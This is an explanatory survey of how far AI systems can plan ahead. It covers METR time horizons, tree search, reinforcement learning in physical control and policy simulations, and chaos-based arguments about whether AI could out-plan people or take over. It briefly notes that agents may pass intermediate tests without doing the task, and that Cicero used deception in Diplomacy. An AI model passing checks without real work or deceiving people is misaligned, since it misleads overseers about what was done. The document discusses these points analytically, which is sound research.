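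A single reward for the whole attempt does not show which steps mattered, so training on a successful attempt reinforces its useless detours along with its good decisions. A failed attempt with 99 good steps and one bad one receives the same reward as an attempt that was bad throughout.

Pretraining helps by raising the success rate before reinforcement learning begins. At 99% per step instead of 90%, the same agent succeeds in 37% of its attempts. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports that reinforcement learning raised a pretrained language model's score on a mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71.0%. The rewards depended on the final answer and the format of the response, not on individual reasoning steps. This worked partly because the model could already solve some problems.

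Intermediate checks help too. Suppose the 90% agent gets a test after every ten steps and can restart from the last test it passed. It passes each test about 35% of the time, so it needs about 29 ten-step attempts to complete the task, instead of 38,000 attempts at the whole task. However, someone has to write those tests, and an agent may learn to pass them without doing the task itself.

The distance to a reward also matters less when the agent can tell early which actions lead toward it. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan measure this in *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023). Their simple learner tries every sequence of the next k actions m times, acting at random afterward, and then takes the first action of the sequence with the best average reward. With A actions available at each step, one decision takes A^k × m attempts. The *effective horizon* H is the smallest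 value of k + log_A(m) that lets the learner reliably choose well, so a decision takes A^H attempts.

A task with 100 steps, four actions per step and an effective horizon of 3 requires 64 attempts per decision, or 6,400 in all, even though there are about 10^60 possible sequences of actions. The reward may be 100 steps away, but the learner has to search only a short distance ahead because good first moves lead to better results on average, even when every later move is random.

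Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan compared the effective horizon with the performance of standard learning algorithms in 155 environments from common benchmarks, such as Atari games. It was better than earlier measures at predicting which environments the algorithms could learn. It also predicted the effects of adding intermediate rewards and of exploring with a pretrained policy instead of a random one. Pretraining may shorten the effective horizon of office work in the same way, but these experiments involved no language models, and the environments had no randomness.

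Machines may learn to handle long tasks without planning far ahead, which would make the fourth premise of Russell's argument, about discovering abstract actions, less of an obstacle. But tasks in which early moves look equally good until the very end remain hard, and looking further ahead would help most with those.

### Adding a search tree

Researchers have also tried giving language models an explicit tree search. *Tree of Thoughts* (Shunyu Yao and colleagues, 2023) tested this on a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24, for example (13 − 9) × (10 − 4). GPT-4 solved 4% of the puzzles when it reasoned step by step. It solved 74% when it proposed several next steps, rated the results and kept the five most promising. Each puzzle takes only three steps, and the result of each step can be calculated exactly.

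The benefit of tree search depends on how well the system can judge unfinished work. *When Is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?* (Chen, White and colleagues, 2024) compared tree search with a simpler method, in which the language model writes several complete answers and a second component picks the best. On mathematics problems and database queries, tree search was clearly better only if the component that judged the answers was right at least 90% of the time. The language models of that time were less accurate, and when they did the judging, tree search was at least 10 to 20 times slower and brought almost no gain.

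DeepSeek tried to reproduce AlphaZero's loop of search and training while developing R1. The system divided answers into parts, searched over the parts with Monte Carlo tree search and a value model, then trained the language model and the value model on the results. *DeepSeek-R1* gives two reasons why this failed. Text allows exponentially more continuations than chess has moves, and limiting the number at each point left the search stuck on mediocre answers. A value model that could judge partial answers was also hard to train, so the loop did not keep improving as AlphaGo's had.

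R1 instead learned to write long chains of reasoning in which it sometimes identifies a mistake, returns to an earlier point and tries a different approach. This is a kind of search in which the language model itself controls when to branch and when to abandon a line of reasoning. Explicit tree search still works well when software can check partial work, as Acharya and colleagues found with Lean proofs. The failures at DeepSeek and in the 2024 comparison therefore seem to come more from the lack of a reliable value function than from search itself.

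### One agent or several

A hierarchy of agents usually uses more computation than a single agent, which makes it hard to tell whether the hierarchy plans better. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a main agent that sends subagents to search the web in parallel. This system did 90.2% better than a single agent on Anthropic's internal test. But systems with several agents used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and single agents about four times as many. On a related browsing test, the number of tokens used explained 80% of the variation in performance.

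*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares agent designs that have the same tools and token budget. A main agent with subagents did 80.9% better than a single agent on financial analysis, where the subagents could study different parts of the question separately. On a task of crafting objects in Minecraft, every design with several agents did 39% to 70% worse than the single agent. Each crafting step uses up materials that later steps may need, and the agents spent part of their budget on messages to each other, which left less for the task.

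Bacchus and Yang's theory would predict this pattern, since splitting a plan saves work only when the parts don't interact. But the comparison tests how to divide labour within a short task, so it does not show whether a hierarchy would help an agent plan over months.

### What METR's time horizons measure

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has the best-known measure of the length of tasks that agents can complete. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and records how long they take. An agent attempts each of more than a hundred tasks, usually six times. METR then fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to the human time, and the *50% time horizon* is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

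The horizon was 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year later. METR (2026), in *Time Horizon 1.1*, found a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period since 2019. The recent figures are much less certain than the early ones because there are few very long tasks, and METR often had to estimate how long people would need for them. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

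The choice of statistical method matters more as agents approach the limit of the test. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) reports that correcting one mistake in the analysis lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

A time horizon is also different from a planning horizon, which is how far ahead an agent considers the effects of its actions. An agent with a 12-hour time horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person 12 hours. Agents usually finish several times faster than people, partly because they take fewer actions and can often write in one step what a programmer would write piece by piece. Some of the progress in time horizons may come from larger steps and better recovery from errors rather than longer plans.

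METR excludes tasks that are long only because they repeat. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems would count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. But the tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and they come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The human completion times are for people new to the project, and someone who knew it well might need far less time. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and their scores dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole.

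### Whether failure becomes less likely as a task goes on

METR's data can also be used to check the p^n rule. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a person. The 50% horizon would then be a half-life, as in radioactive decay. An agent that completes a day's work half the time would complete two days' work a quarter of the time.

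If an agent's failure rate is constant throughout a task, its 80% horizon (the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time) should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 32%, of its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 25%, which was close given the noise. The fit suggested that long tasks are chains of subtasks in which failing one means failing the whole task, and that the agents of the time were poor at recovering from mistakes. People did better on long tasks than this model predicts. They succeeded about half the time at 1.5 hours and more than 20% of the time at 12 hours, compared with a predicted 6%.

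Ord changed his mind in February 2026 in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, which credits an analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton fitted the curve exp(−(t/s)^k), where t is the length of the task, s sets the scale and k sets the shape. The failure rate is constant when k is 1 and falls as the task goes on when k is below 1. Hamilton found a k of about 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for people.

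The shape of the curve greatly affects the estimated horizon at high reliability. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, a constant failure rate gives a 99% horizon of about ten minutes, while k = 0.6 gives about 37 seconds. METR's type of curve fits the data slightly better and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times longer than Hamilton's, so Ord concludes that nobody knows how long a task agents can do with 99% reliability.

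The hourly failure rate can fall over the course of a task even if agents don't become more reliable as they work. For example, if half the tasks of any length are easy and half are hard, and an agent gets through each hour of an easy task with probability 90% and each hour of a hard one with probability 20%, it completes 55% of one-hour tasks and 42.5% of two-hour tasks. The second hour appears much safer than the first. The risk is constant within every task, but most hard tasks fail in the first hour, so the tasks that remain are mostly easy.

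Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that curves like METR's cannot distinguish these explanations, but that repeating the same task can. In the example, two runs at the same one-hour task both succeed (0.81 + 0.04)/2 = 42.5% of the time, which equals the success rate for a single run at a two-hour task. If both runs succeeded more often than the two-hour rate, that would suggest that the failure rate rises within a task, and if less often, that it falls.

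Zhao applied this test to METR's data. For five leading models in the first version of METR's test, the results were evidence against a constant or falling failure rate. In the newer version, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. The method also assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, which the data cannot confirm. Another possible explanation is that human time is a poor guide to how difficult a task is for agents. GPT-5's results fit this explanation. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

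### Unfamiliar games and open research questions

ARC-AGI-3 tests agents on small interactive games with no instructions, so the agent has to discover the rules and the goal by trying moves. People can solve all of them. When the test came out in March 2026, the highest score by a leading language model was 0.5%. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September with the standard *harness*, the software that connects a language model to the test. It scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the context. ARC Prize uses the lower figure for comparisons with other models. The gap shows how much an agent's performance can depend on what it keeps in its context, even with the same language model.

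Results from real research work are lower and more uneven. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports OpenAI's own figures for October 2026. Agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. If the failure rate were constant and the tasks equally difficult, doubling the length would have reduced 46% to 21% rather than 35%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but 25% of the time at writing software for running trained models.

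In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam estimates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for unclear requests and faulty tools. Extrapolating from METR's tests would give task lengths 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. His estimates are compatible with OpenAI's 46% because agents fail at many short tasks and complete many long ones.

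Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents that also had to decide what was worth doing. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and asked the papers' authors to grade the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on either question. Two papers are a small sample, but over six days a bad choice of direction can matter more than any single coding error.

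METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. But when METR asked language models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Neither task can be checked automatically, and reinforcement learning has helped language models most in coding and mathematics, where software can check answers.

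## Search and learned planning in control, negotiation, business and public policy

Software can't check a tax law or a negotiation the way it can check a proof, so for problems such as these researchers usually build a simulator, train a system to do well in it and then test whether the results hold up outside it. How well this works depends largely on how predictable the simulated thing is. Video software behaves the same way every time and a physical machine nearly does, but winds are harder to predict, and people change their behaviour when the rules change.

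### Compressing video

Video services want small files and good picture quality. For each frame, the encoder must choose a setting that determines how much detail to keep. Data used on one frame is not available for later ones, so each choice affects the rest of the video. VP9, a common format for online video, allows 256 settings per frame, fewer than the 362 moves in Go.

Mankowitz, Broshear and colleagues (2022), in *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression*, used MuZero to choose compression settings, aiming for the best picture quality within a data limit. Some videos are much harder to compress than others, so a raw quality score is a poor measure of how good the choices were. The researchers therefore made the program compete against its own earlier results on the same video, which turned compression into a game with wins and losses.

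At equal quality, the files were on average 6.28% smaller than those from the standard open-source encoder, which processes each video twice. MuZero also stayed within its data limits more reliably. File size can be measured directly, so the saving does not depend on a simulator being accurate. DeepMind reported in 2022 that a version running on part of YouTube's traffic had reduced the data used by about 4%.

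### Planning a chemical synthesis

A chemist who wants to make a complicated molecule works backwards. She looks for a reaction that would produce it from simpler molecules, then for ways to make those, until she reaches ingredients she can buy. The result is an AND-OR tree like that of a Lean proof, because she needs only one reaction for each molecule but all of that reaction's ingredients.

In 2018, Marwin Segler and colleagues applied Monte Carlo tree search to planning chemical syntheses, using neural networks trained on published reactions. Their program found routes for almost twice as many molecules as an older search method, and was thirty times faster. In a blind comparison, chemists rated its routes about as highly as published ones. However, a reaction that a network scores highly and a chemist finds plausible may still fail in the laboratory, whereas the proof checker Lean rejects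 an invalid proof step immediately.

### Holding a plasma in shape

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnets to confine plasma, a gas hot enough for nuclear fusion. Engineers normally design a new set of controls for each plasma shape they want to study. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) trained a network to control the plasma in a physics simulator, rewarding it according to how closely the plasma matched the target shape. Axios' *This AI can control the fuel for fusion energy* (2022) reports that the network takes in 90 observations of the plasma and adjusts the magnetic coils.

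Degrave and colleagues then ran the network on a real tokamak in Switzerland, where it produced several plasma shapes, including a "snowflake" and two separate plasmas at once. Traditional engineering can also produce such shapes, but Georgescu (2022) points out in *Machine learning helps control tokamak plasmas* that the learned approach is more straightforward. The experiment therefore showed a saving in design effort.

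The network sends about 10,000 commands a second, and an experiment lasts at most a few seconds, so it takes many steps in very little time. Russell describes the same pattern for muscle commands. The work has continued in simulation, and a later note in Google DeepMind's *Accelerating fusion science through learned plasma control* (2022) mentions TORAX, a plasma simulator the company released in May 2024.

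### Keeping a balloon in place

Loon, a company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, used balloons in the stratosphere to provide internet access. The balloons had no engines to push them sideways, so they could steer only by rising or sinking to find a wind blowing in a useful direction. To stay near one place, a balloon might have to drift away for hours to reach a wind that would carry it back.

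In *Autonomous navigation of stratospheric balloons using reinforcement learning* (2020), the controller chooses whether a balloon ascends, descends or stays at the same height, and earns a reward of 1 whenever the balloon is within 50 kilometres of its station. Training maximised the discounted sum of these rewards, so the discount factor determines how much a long detour is worth. If the controller made a decision every three minutes with a discount factor of 0.99, a reward five hours away would count for about 37% of an immediate one.

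Wind measurements in the stratosphere are sparse, and forecasts are often wrong. So in *Autonomous navigation of stratospheric balloons using reinforcement learning*, Bellemare, Candido and colleagues (2020) trained a balloon controller on many altered versions of past winds, so that it would not depend on one accurate forecast. They then tested it on real balloons, including in a 39-day controlled experiment over the Pacific, where it outperformed Loon's previous algorithm. *Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, published by Loon, describes how the company adopted the controller across its fleet. Loon, which closed in 2021, believed this was the first use of reinforcement learning in a working aerospace system.

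The balloon and plasma controllers are the clearest cases of training in a simulator that carried over to physical machines. Each is a learned policy that reacts to its latest observations and runs no tree search while operating, much like AlphaGo Zero's network playing without search. They therefore provide little evidence about the value of looking ahead at the moment of decision.

### Negotiating in Diplomacy

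Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe. They negotiate in private before each turn, then all move at the same time, and nothing forces them to keep their promises. The rules are as exact as those of chess, but a player also has to predict what six other people will do.

Self-play alone does not prepare a program to cooperate with people in Diplomacy. A program trained only with copies of itself may rely on forms of cooperation that no person would recognise, and so fail to find allies. This problem does not arise in chess, where a program can prepare for the strongest possible reply and has an easier task if a human opponent plays a weaker one.

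Cicero, which Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, built at Meta, starts by predicting each player's moves from the board and the conversations so far. A planner then adjusts the predictions, on the assumption that players follow human habits but also prefer moves that help them. It gives each move a a probability proportional to

τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ).

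Here τ(a) is the probability that a person would make move a, and Q(a) is the move's expected value given what the others are likely to do. A larger λ gives more weight to human habits. Suppose an ally keeps her promises in 90% of similar situations, and that the expected value to her is 0.3 if she keeps this one and 0.4 if she breaks it. With λ = 0.1, the predicted probability that she keeps it is 77%. With λ = 0.02, it drops to 6%, because almost all the weight is now on her self-interest.

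Cicero chooses its own move in the same framework, and a language model writes messages that fit the planned moves. When new messages arrive, Cicero predicts and plans again. In 40 games in an anonymous online league, Cicero scored more than twice the average of its human opponents and ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game.

However, Cicero planned only a short way ahead. It considered how a conversation would affect moves in the current turn and relied on a value function for the rest of the game. It did not work out how a lie in one turn might lose it an ally five turns later.

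Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, ran two dozen more games, with over 200 hours of human play. Cicero again consistently outplayed people, but it was weak at persuasion and deception. It won mainly through strategy on the board, the part of Diplomacy most like chess.

### Running a business

In business, auctions can have rules as exact as a game's, because the seller writes them. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) reviews neural networks that design such rules. One network, RegretNet, rediscovered the best designs known for cases economists had already solved. In some unsolved cases, its designs brought the seller more revenue than earlier ones.

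A longer horizon can hurt the seller, because bidders who meet repeatedly can learn to keep their bids low together. Tacchetti and colleagues describe simulations in which learning bidders did this more often when winners paid their own bids than when they paid the second-highest bid. A bidder who bids slightly more wins today's auction but may end the low prices for all the bidders.

Running a whole company involves many more kinds of decision. In 2024, researchers at the University of Cambridge had people and OpenAI's language model GPT-4o manage companies in a simulated car industry. GPT-4o did better than the people on most measures, including profit, but the simulated board dismissed it sooner. It had pursued growth in ways that could work well in normal years but left the company exposed to sudden shocks, such as a collapse in demand.

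Vending-Bench, introduced by Andon Labs in 2025, simulates a much smaller business over a longer run. An agent starts with $500 and must stock a vending machine, set prices and pay a daily fee. In the original results, an agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with about $2,200 on average, compared with $844 for the one person who tried it. But the agent's results varied widely. In one run, it misunderstood when a delivery would arrive, decided that the business had failed and stopped trading. Later models have scored higher.

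Real customers were harder to handle than simulated ones. In 2025, Anthropic let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month, and the shop lost money. Staff talked the agent into discounts, and it sold metal cubes below cost. No single decision required much foresight, and a person running the shop would probably have noticed the pattern of losses within days.

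### A simulated tax system

Higher income taxes can make incomes more equal, but they may discourage people from working. The economist Emmanuel Saez derived a formula for the best tax rates that uses the distribution of incomes and their *elasticity*, a measure of how strongly incomes respond to taxes. His model has only one step, in which the government sets the rates and people decide how much to work.

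*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022) simulates an economy over ten tax years of 100 steps each. Four or ten workers move around a grid, gather wood and stone, trade them, and build houses in return for coins. More skilled workers earn more for each house. At the start of each year, a planner sets the tax rate for each income bracket, and each worker receives an equal share of the revenue.

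Each worker tries to maximise

(C^(1−η) − 1)/(1 − η) − L,

where C is the worker's coins, L is the total labour so far and η sets how quickly extra coins lose their value. With η = 0.5, an extra 44 coins add 4 points for a worker who has 100 coins, but only 2.1 points for one who has 400. The planner maximises either a weighted average of these scores, which gives more weight to poorer workers, or equality multiplied by productivity. Under the second objective, an economy with an equality of 0.7 and an output of 800 coins scores 560. It beats one with an equality of 0.5 and an output of 1,000, which scores 500.

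The planner and the workers all learn through reinforcement learning. Zheng and colleagues call this two-level learning, but the levels are the government and its citizens, not abstract and primitive actions. Learning is unstable because each change in taxes changes what the workers should do, and workers who have not yet adapted give the planner misleading feedback. A worker who has not learned to earn much may also learn to do nothing, because taxes and the effort of working outweigh the benefits.

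To avoid this, Zheng and colleagues introduced labour costs gradually, and then taxes. At first the tax rates were highly random, so the workers learned to respond to many different rates. The planner began to optimise taxes only after about 30 million steps. When it started too early, it failed to improve.

In a one-step economy with 100 workers, the planner chose almost the same taxes as Saez's formula, which was a useful check on the method. In the longer simulation, it did better than the formula, and the table shows the approximate improvement on one of the maps.

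| Workers | Weighted average of workers' scores | Equality × productivity |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8% | 12% |
| 10 | 2% | 8.6% |

Trade explains part of the gain. When the planner raised the tax on incomes between 204 and 510 coins, only the most skilled worker paid it directly. But this worker then bought less wood and stone, so the poorest workers earned less too. Saez's formula assumes that one person's response to a tax does not affect anyone else's income.

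Workers also learned to lower their taxes by moving income between years. Suppose the tax is 50% on the first 100 coins and 20% on anything above that. A worker who earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 100 in total, while one who earns nothing and then 200 pays 70. The planner's taxes did well despite this behavior, which a one-step model cannot represent.

Zheng and colleagues helped the formula by trying many elasticity values and using the one that worked best. The comparison still favoured the planner, because it was trained and tested in the same simulated economy. The result shows how much learning can add when the simulator is accurate, which is difficult to achieve for a real country.

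### The tax schedule meets real people

An earlier version, *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020), includes a test with people. American workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk played a similar game for real money, in groups of four and for five minutes at a time. The researchers removed trading because they could not design an interface that people found usable. They also divided the tax-bracket limits by three because people earned less than the simulated workers.

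The learned taxes did about as well as Saez's formula on equality multiplied by productivity. On a measure that gave more weight to poorer players, they did significantly better than the formula, a version of US federal taxes, and no taxes. People also behaved in ways the simulated workers had not, such as blocking others from resources or trapping them in corners.

In that version's simulations, the planner had beaten Saez's formula by 16% on equality multiplied by productivity. Human behaviour can't explain the whole loss of that advantage, because the planner behind the 16% adjusted taxes every year, while the people played under one fixed schedule. In simulation, that schedule had been no more than competitive with the formula. The test shows that a learned schedule can work with real players, but it didn't include the long-range planner.

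Tacchetti and colleagues note that the original planner set tax rates above 50% at every income level, and up to 80% for people on lower incomes, which few governments would consider. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that the ranking of tax systems depends on the researchers' choice of welfare measure and on the assumption that people can respond only in ways the simulation includes. For example, the simulated workers can't hide income, so a tax schedule that encourages evasion would not rank any lower for it.

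### Rules that people vote for

Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, trained a system to win votes and so avoided choosing a measure of welfare. In their game, four players receive coins in each of ten rounds and decide how many to put into a shared fund. The fund grows by 60%, and a rule determines how to divide it. If it is divided equally, a player gets back only 0.4 of a coin for each coin contributed. Each player therefore does best by keeping everything, although all four would gain if they all contributed.

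One of the four players received ten coins a round. The other three each received a smaller, equal amount in some games and ten coins in others. The researchers first trained networks to imitate people's choices in earlier games. They then trained a second system to find a division rule that would win the networks' simulated votes, and tested the rule on new people. Each group played under two rules and voted on which to use again.

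| Rival to the learned rule | Votes for the learned rule |
|---|---|
| Divide the fund equally | 66.2% |
| Pay each player in proportion to coins contributed | 60.8% |
| Pay according to the share of their own coins that players contributed | 54.5% |
| A rule trained on perfectly self-interested simulated players | 57.2% |
| People trained to divide the fund | 62.4% |

The learned rule also paid players according to the share of their coins they contributed, but it gave almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half. Its lead over the closest rival rule disappeared when the starting amounts were most unequal.

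The fourth comparison shows why imitating people mattered. The rule trained on self-interested players favoured the three poorer players so heavily that the richer player stopped contributing, which left less for everybody. When all players started with the same amount, the two learned rules did about equally well.

The last comparison is the closest of these experiments to a contest with human policy-makers. The human referees could earn £2 per vote and could use what had happened in earlier rounds, while the learned rule had no memory. But the referees had practised for only about an hour. The rule had learned in training which divisions tended to win votes after ten rounds, and it did no planning during the game.

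### Forty rounds with a shared resource

*Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) describes a later experiment that required more attention to the future. A shared pool started with 200 coins. Each round, a system allocated some of the pool to four players, who decided how much to return. Returned coins grew by 40%, but the pool could never exceed 200. The system's objective was to maximise the total number of coins that players kept over the whole game.

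If the system hands out all 200 coins, the players have to return about 143 to refill the pool, because 143 × 1.4 is 200, and can keep the other 57. Doing this for 40 rounds gives them nearly 2,300 coins, while keeping everything in the first round gives them 200 and ends the game. But any one player gains by returning less and relying on the others.

Koster and colleagues again trained the system on simulated players that imitated people, then tested it with real groups. Under equal allocation, only 5% of games lasted 40 rounds with all four players still receiving coins. Allocating coins in proportion to what players had returned kept 60% of games going, but never with all four players. A player who returned little received little the next time and could permanently end up with nothing.

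The learned system kept 65% of games going, and just over half of those still had all four players. The players kept about 150% more coins in total than under the best simple rule, and shared them more equally than under proportional allocation. The system was more generous when the pool was full, and it only briefly excluded players who returned too little. Koster and colleagues turned this behaviour into a simple rule that people could understand. It worked equally well, and players preferred it.

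This is good evidence that a system trained in simulation can find a policy that benefits real people over many rounds. The simulated players closely matched the real ones on several measures. The simulation predicted that games would last an average of 271 rounds under the learned system, but the real groups in that test stopped at 40, so the test could not check that forecast.

### Simulated citizens and real ones

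To use such a method, a government needs a model of how its citizens will respond to a policy they have never experienced. Tacchetti and colleagues describe this problem as circular, because researchers need a good model of people to find a good policy, but need data on people living under that policy to build the model. In a game, researchers can alternate between the two, but a country can't try several tax systems in a few months. One game project started with random rules and repeated the cycle of collecting data and retraining about seven times, until its rule was more popular than strong alternatives designed by people.

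Imitation also fails when a whole group changes its behaviour at once. Tacchetti and colleagues give the example of the telephone, which became much more useful once enough people had one. A model trained on earlier behaviour would not have predicted the jump in demand. People who know that a system is learning from them may also change their behaviour to influence the policy it produces.

*Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021) applied the AI Economist's method to the Covid-19 pandemic. The simulator combined a standard model of how infections spread with a model of how restrictions affect jobs. Tacchetti and colleagues explain that it reproduced some of what had happened and found a policy predicted to limit deaths without a large loss of employment. That prediction depends on both models being right about restrictions that no government had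 tried. The paper presents the work as a proof of concept and does not endorse using its policies.

Language models offer another way to simulate citizens. In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues gave a language model transcripts of two-hour interviews with about 1,000 Americans and asked it to answer a social survey as each of them. The model matched people's original answers 85% as well as the people themselves did when they retook the survey two weeks later. That is a strong result for survey questions, but it doesn't show that the model could predict how the same people would change their work or spending after several years of a new tax.

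Tacchetti and colleagues concluded in June 2025 that research on machine-designed policies was still largely at the proof-of-concept stage and that the policies were not ready for real use. The AI Economist, Democratic AI and the shared pool were tested with real people only in online games, and the pandemic policy was tested only in simulation. None of these tests shows a machine's long-range public policy beating the decisions of human policy-makers.

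## How far ahead planning pays when the world is hard to predict

Companies and governments have to plan years ahead, even though events often surprise them. If distant consequences are too hard to predict, a machine gains little by looking further ahead than people do, however good its abstract actions are, and Russell's conclusion fails.

### An AI engineer and an AI chief executive

Barak and Edelman (2022) make this objection in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, although they expect AI to overtake people in software engineering, hacking, marketing and parts of science. They also accept, for the sake of argument, that someone will build an AI able to carry out strategies over years, but they doubt that this ability would be much of an advantage.

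They call a goal short-term if people can judge the result on its own merits. Designing a bridge, writing a piece of software and winning a game of chess all count as short-term. A long-term goal, such as raising a company's value over a decade, requires a strategy that nobody can assess with confidence until someone has carried it out.

Barak and Edelman mainly argue that skill at processing information helps less as the horizon grows. A shop can forecast tomorrow's ice-cream sales from the weather report, and a better model will beat a worse one. For a day eleven months away, the best forecast is close to the average for the time of year, which anyone can look up. They cite the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, who advises forecasters to work only on questions that are too hard for a rule of thumb but still possible to answer.

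An AI engineer would therefore have a larger advantage over human engineers than an AI chief executive would have over human executives. Barak and Edelman also distinguish the AI executive from an AI adviser. An adviser might recommend selling a product at a loss to win market share, and the board could understand why. The executive's strategy might have no short explanation, like a queen sacrifice in chess that only a huge tree of moves and replies can justify. The company would have to follow it to the end without understanding it. Barak and Edelman see little or no evidence that such strategies work outside games.

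They also change the competitors to one firm with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and another run entirely by AI. They expect long-range planning to bring the smallest returns, and it is the second firm's only extra asset because both firms have the same short-range tools.

Chess is an awkward precedent for the human-led firm. Teams of people and programs used to beat programs playing alone, but Barak and Edelman mention in a footnote that no major tournament for such teams seems to have been held since AlphaZero, presumably because the people no longer helped. Their case therefore depends on business being much less predictable than chess. One reader of the essay objected that Barak and Edelman have to rule out every long strategy, because an AI needs to find only one that works.

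### How fast small errors grow

A system is *chaotic* if small differences in its starting state grow exponentially. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every two days. An initial error e₀ becomes e₀ × 2^(t/2) after t days, so the forecast stays useful until the error reaches some tolerable size E, which happens at

t = 2 × log₂(E/e₀).

| Improvement in the first measurement | Extra days of useful forecast |
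|---|---|
| 10 times | 6.6 |
| 1,000 times | 20 |
| 1,000,000 times | 40 |

Abstract actions can't remove this exponential growth, because it comes from the world itself and not from the number of plans to examine. So even a planner with unlimited computing power would face it.

The limit may be even stricter for weather. Edward Lorenz, a founder of modern chaos theory, argued in 1969 that errors in small details of the atmosphere grow faster than errors in large ones. If each further thousandfold improvement extended the forecast by half as many days as the one before, the total would be 20 + 10 + 5 + … days and would never reach 40.

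In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson of AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, argue that chaos makes some predictions impossible even for arbitrarily capable machines, because nobody can measure anything with perfect precision. Their simplest example is a pinball bouncing between round disks. According to AI Impacts' *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold with each bounce. After 12 bounces it has grown by a factor of 244 million, so an error the size of an atom has become as large as a disk. The rules are simple and fully known, yet measuring the ball's position a thousand times more precisely would let someone predict only about four more bounces.

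*Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* replies that arguments of this kind tend to rule out human planning too. If plans require prediction and chaos is common, people shouldn't be able to plan, but they do. The paper concludes that the important question is whether people have already found most of the regularities in the world. Chaos limits how well particular things can be predicted, but doesn't show how close people are to that limit. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) makes a similar distinction using games, noting that people play tic-tac-toe perfectly and chess far from perfectly, while nobody can plan a pinball shot through more than a few bounces.

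### Weather beyond two weeks

Weather is a good test of whether better machines can extend how far ahead we can usefully predict. According to AI Impacts, detailed simulations of the weather more than about ten days ahead do worse than historical averages for the place and season.

Machine learning has improved forecasts within that period. In 2023, DeepMind's GraphCast beat the leading conventional forecast on 90% of 1,380 measures, looking up to ten days ahead. Its successor GenCast, which gives probabilities for different outcomes, beat the leading conventional system of that type on most measures up to 15 days ahead. This fits Barak and Edelman's view that additional skill helps most at middle distances.

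A 2025 experiment by Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim suggests that the limit itself may be further away. They adjusted GraphCast's starting conditions until its forecasts matched the weather that followed. The average error at ten days fell by 86%, and the forecasts remained useful beyond 30 days. Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the adjustments used the later weather. Some of the adjustments probably compensated for GraphCast's own mistakes, since they reduced errors in another weather model by at most 21%.

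Tobias Selz and George Craig found in 2023 that a machine-learning weather model failed to reproduce the rapid growth of very small errors. A model with this fault will make the atmosphere look more predictable than it is. The limit for detailed forecasts might be two weeks or a month, but either is too short to help someone choose a date for an outdoor wedding next summer.

### Averages and slow processes

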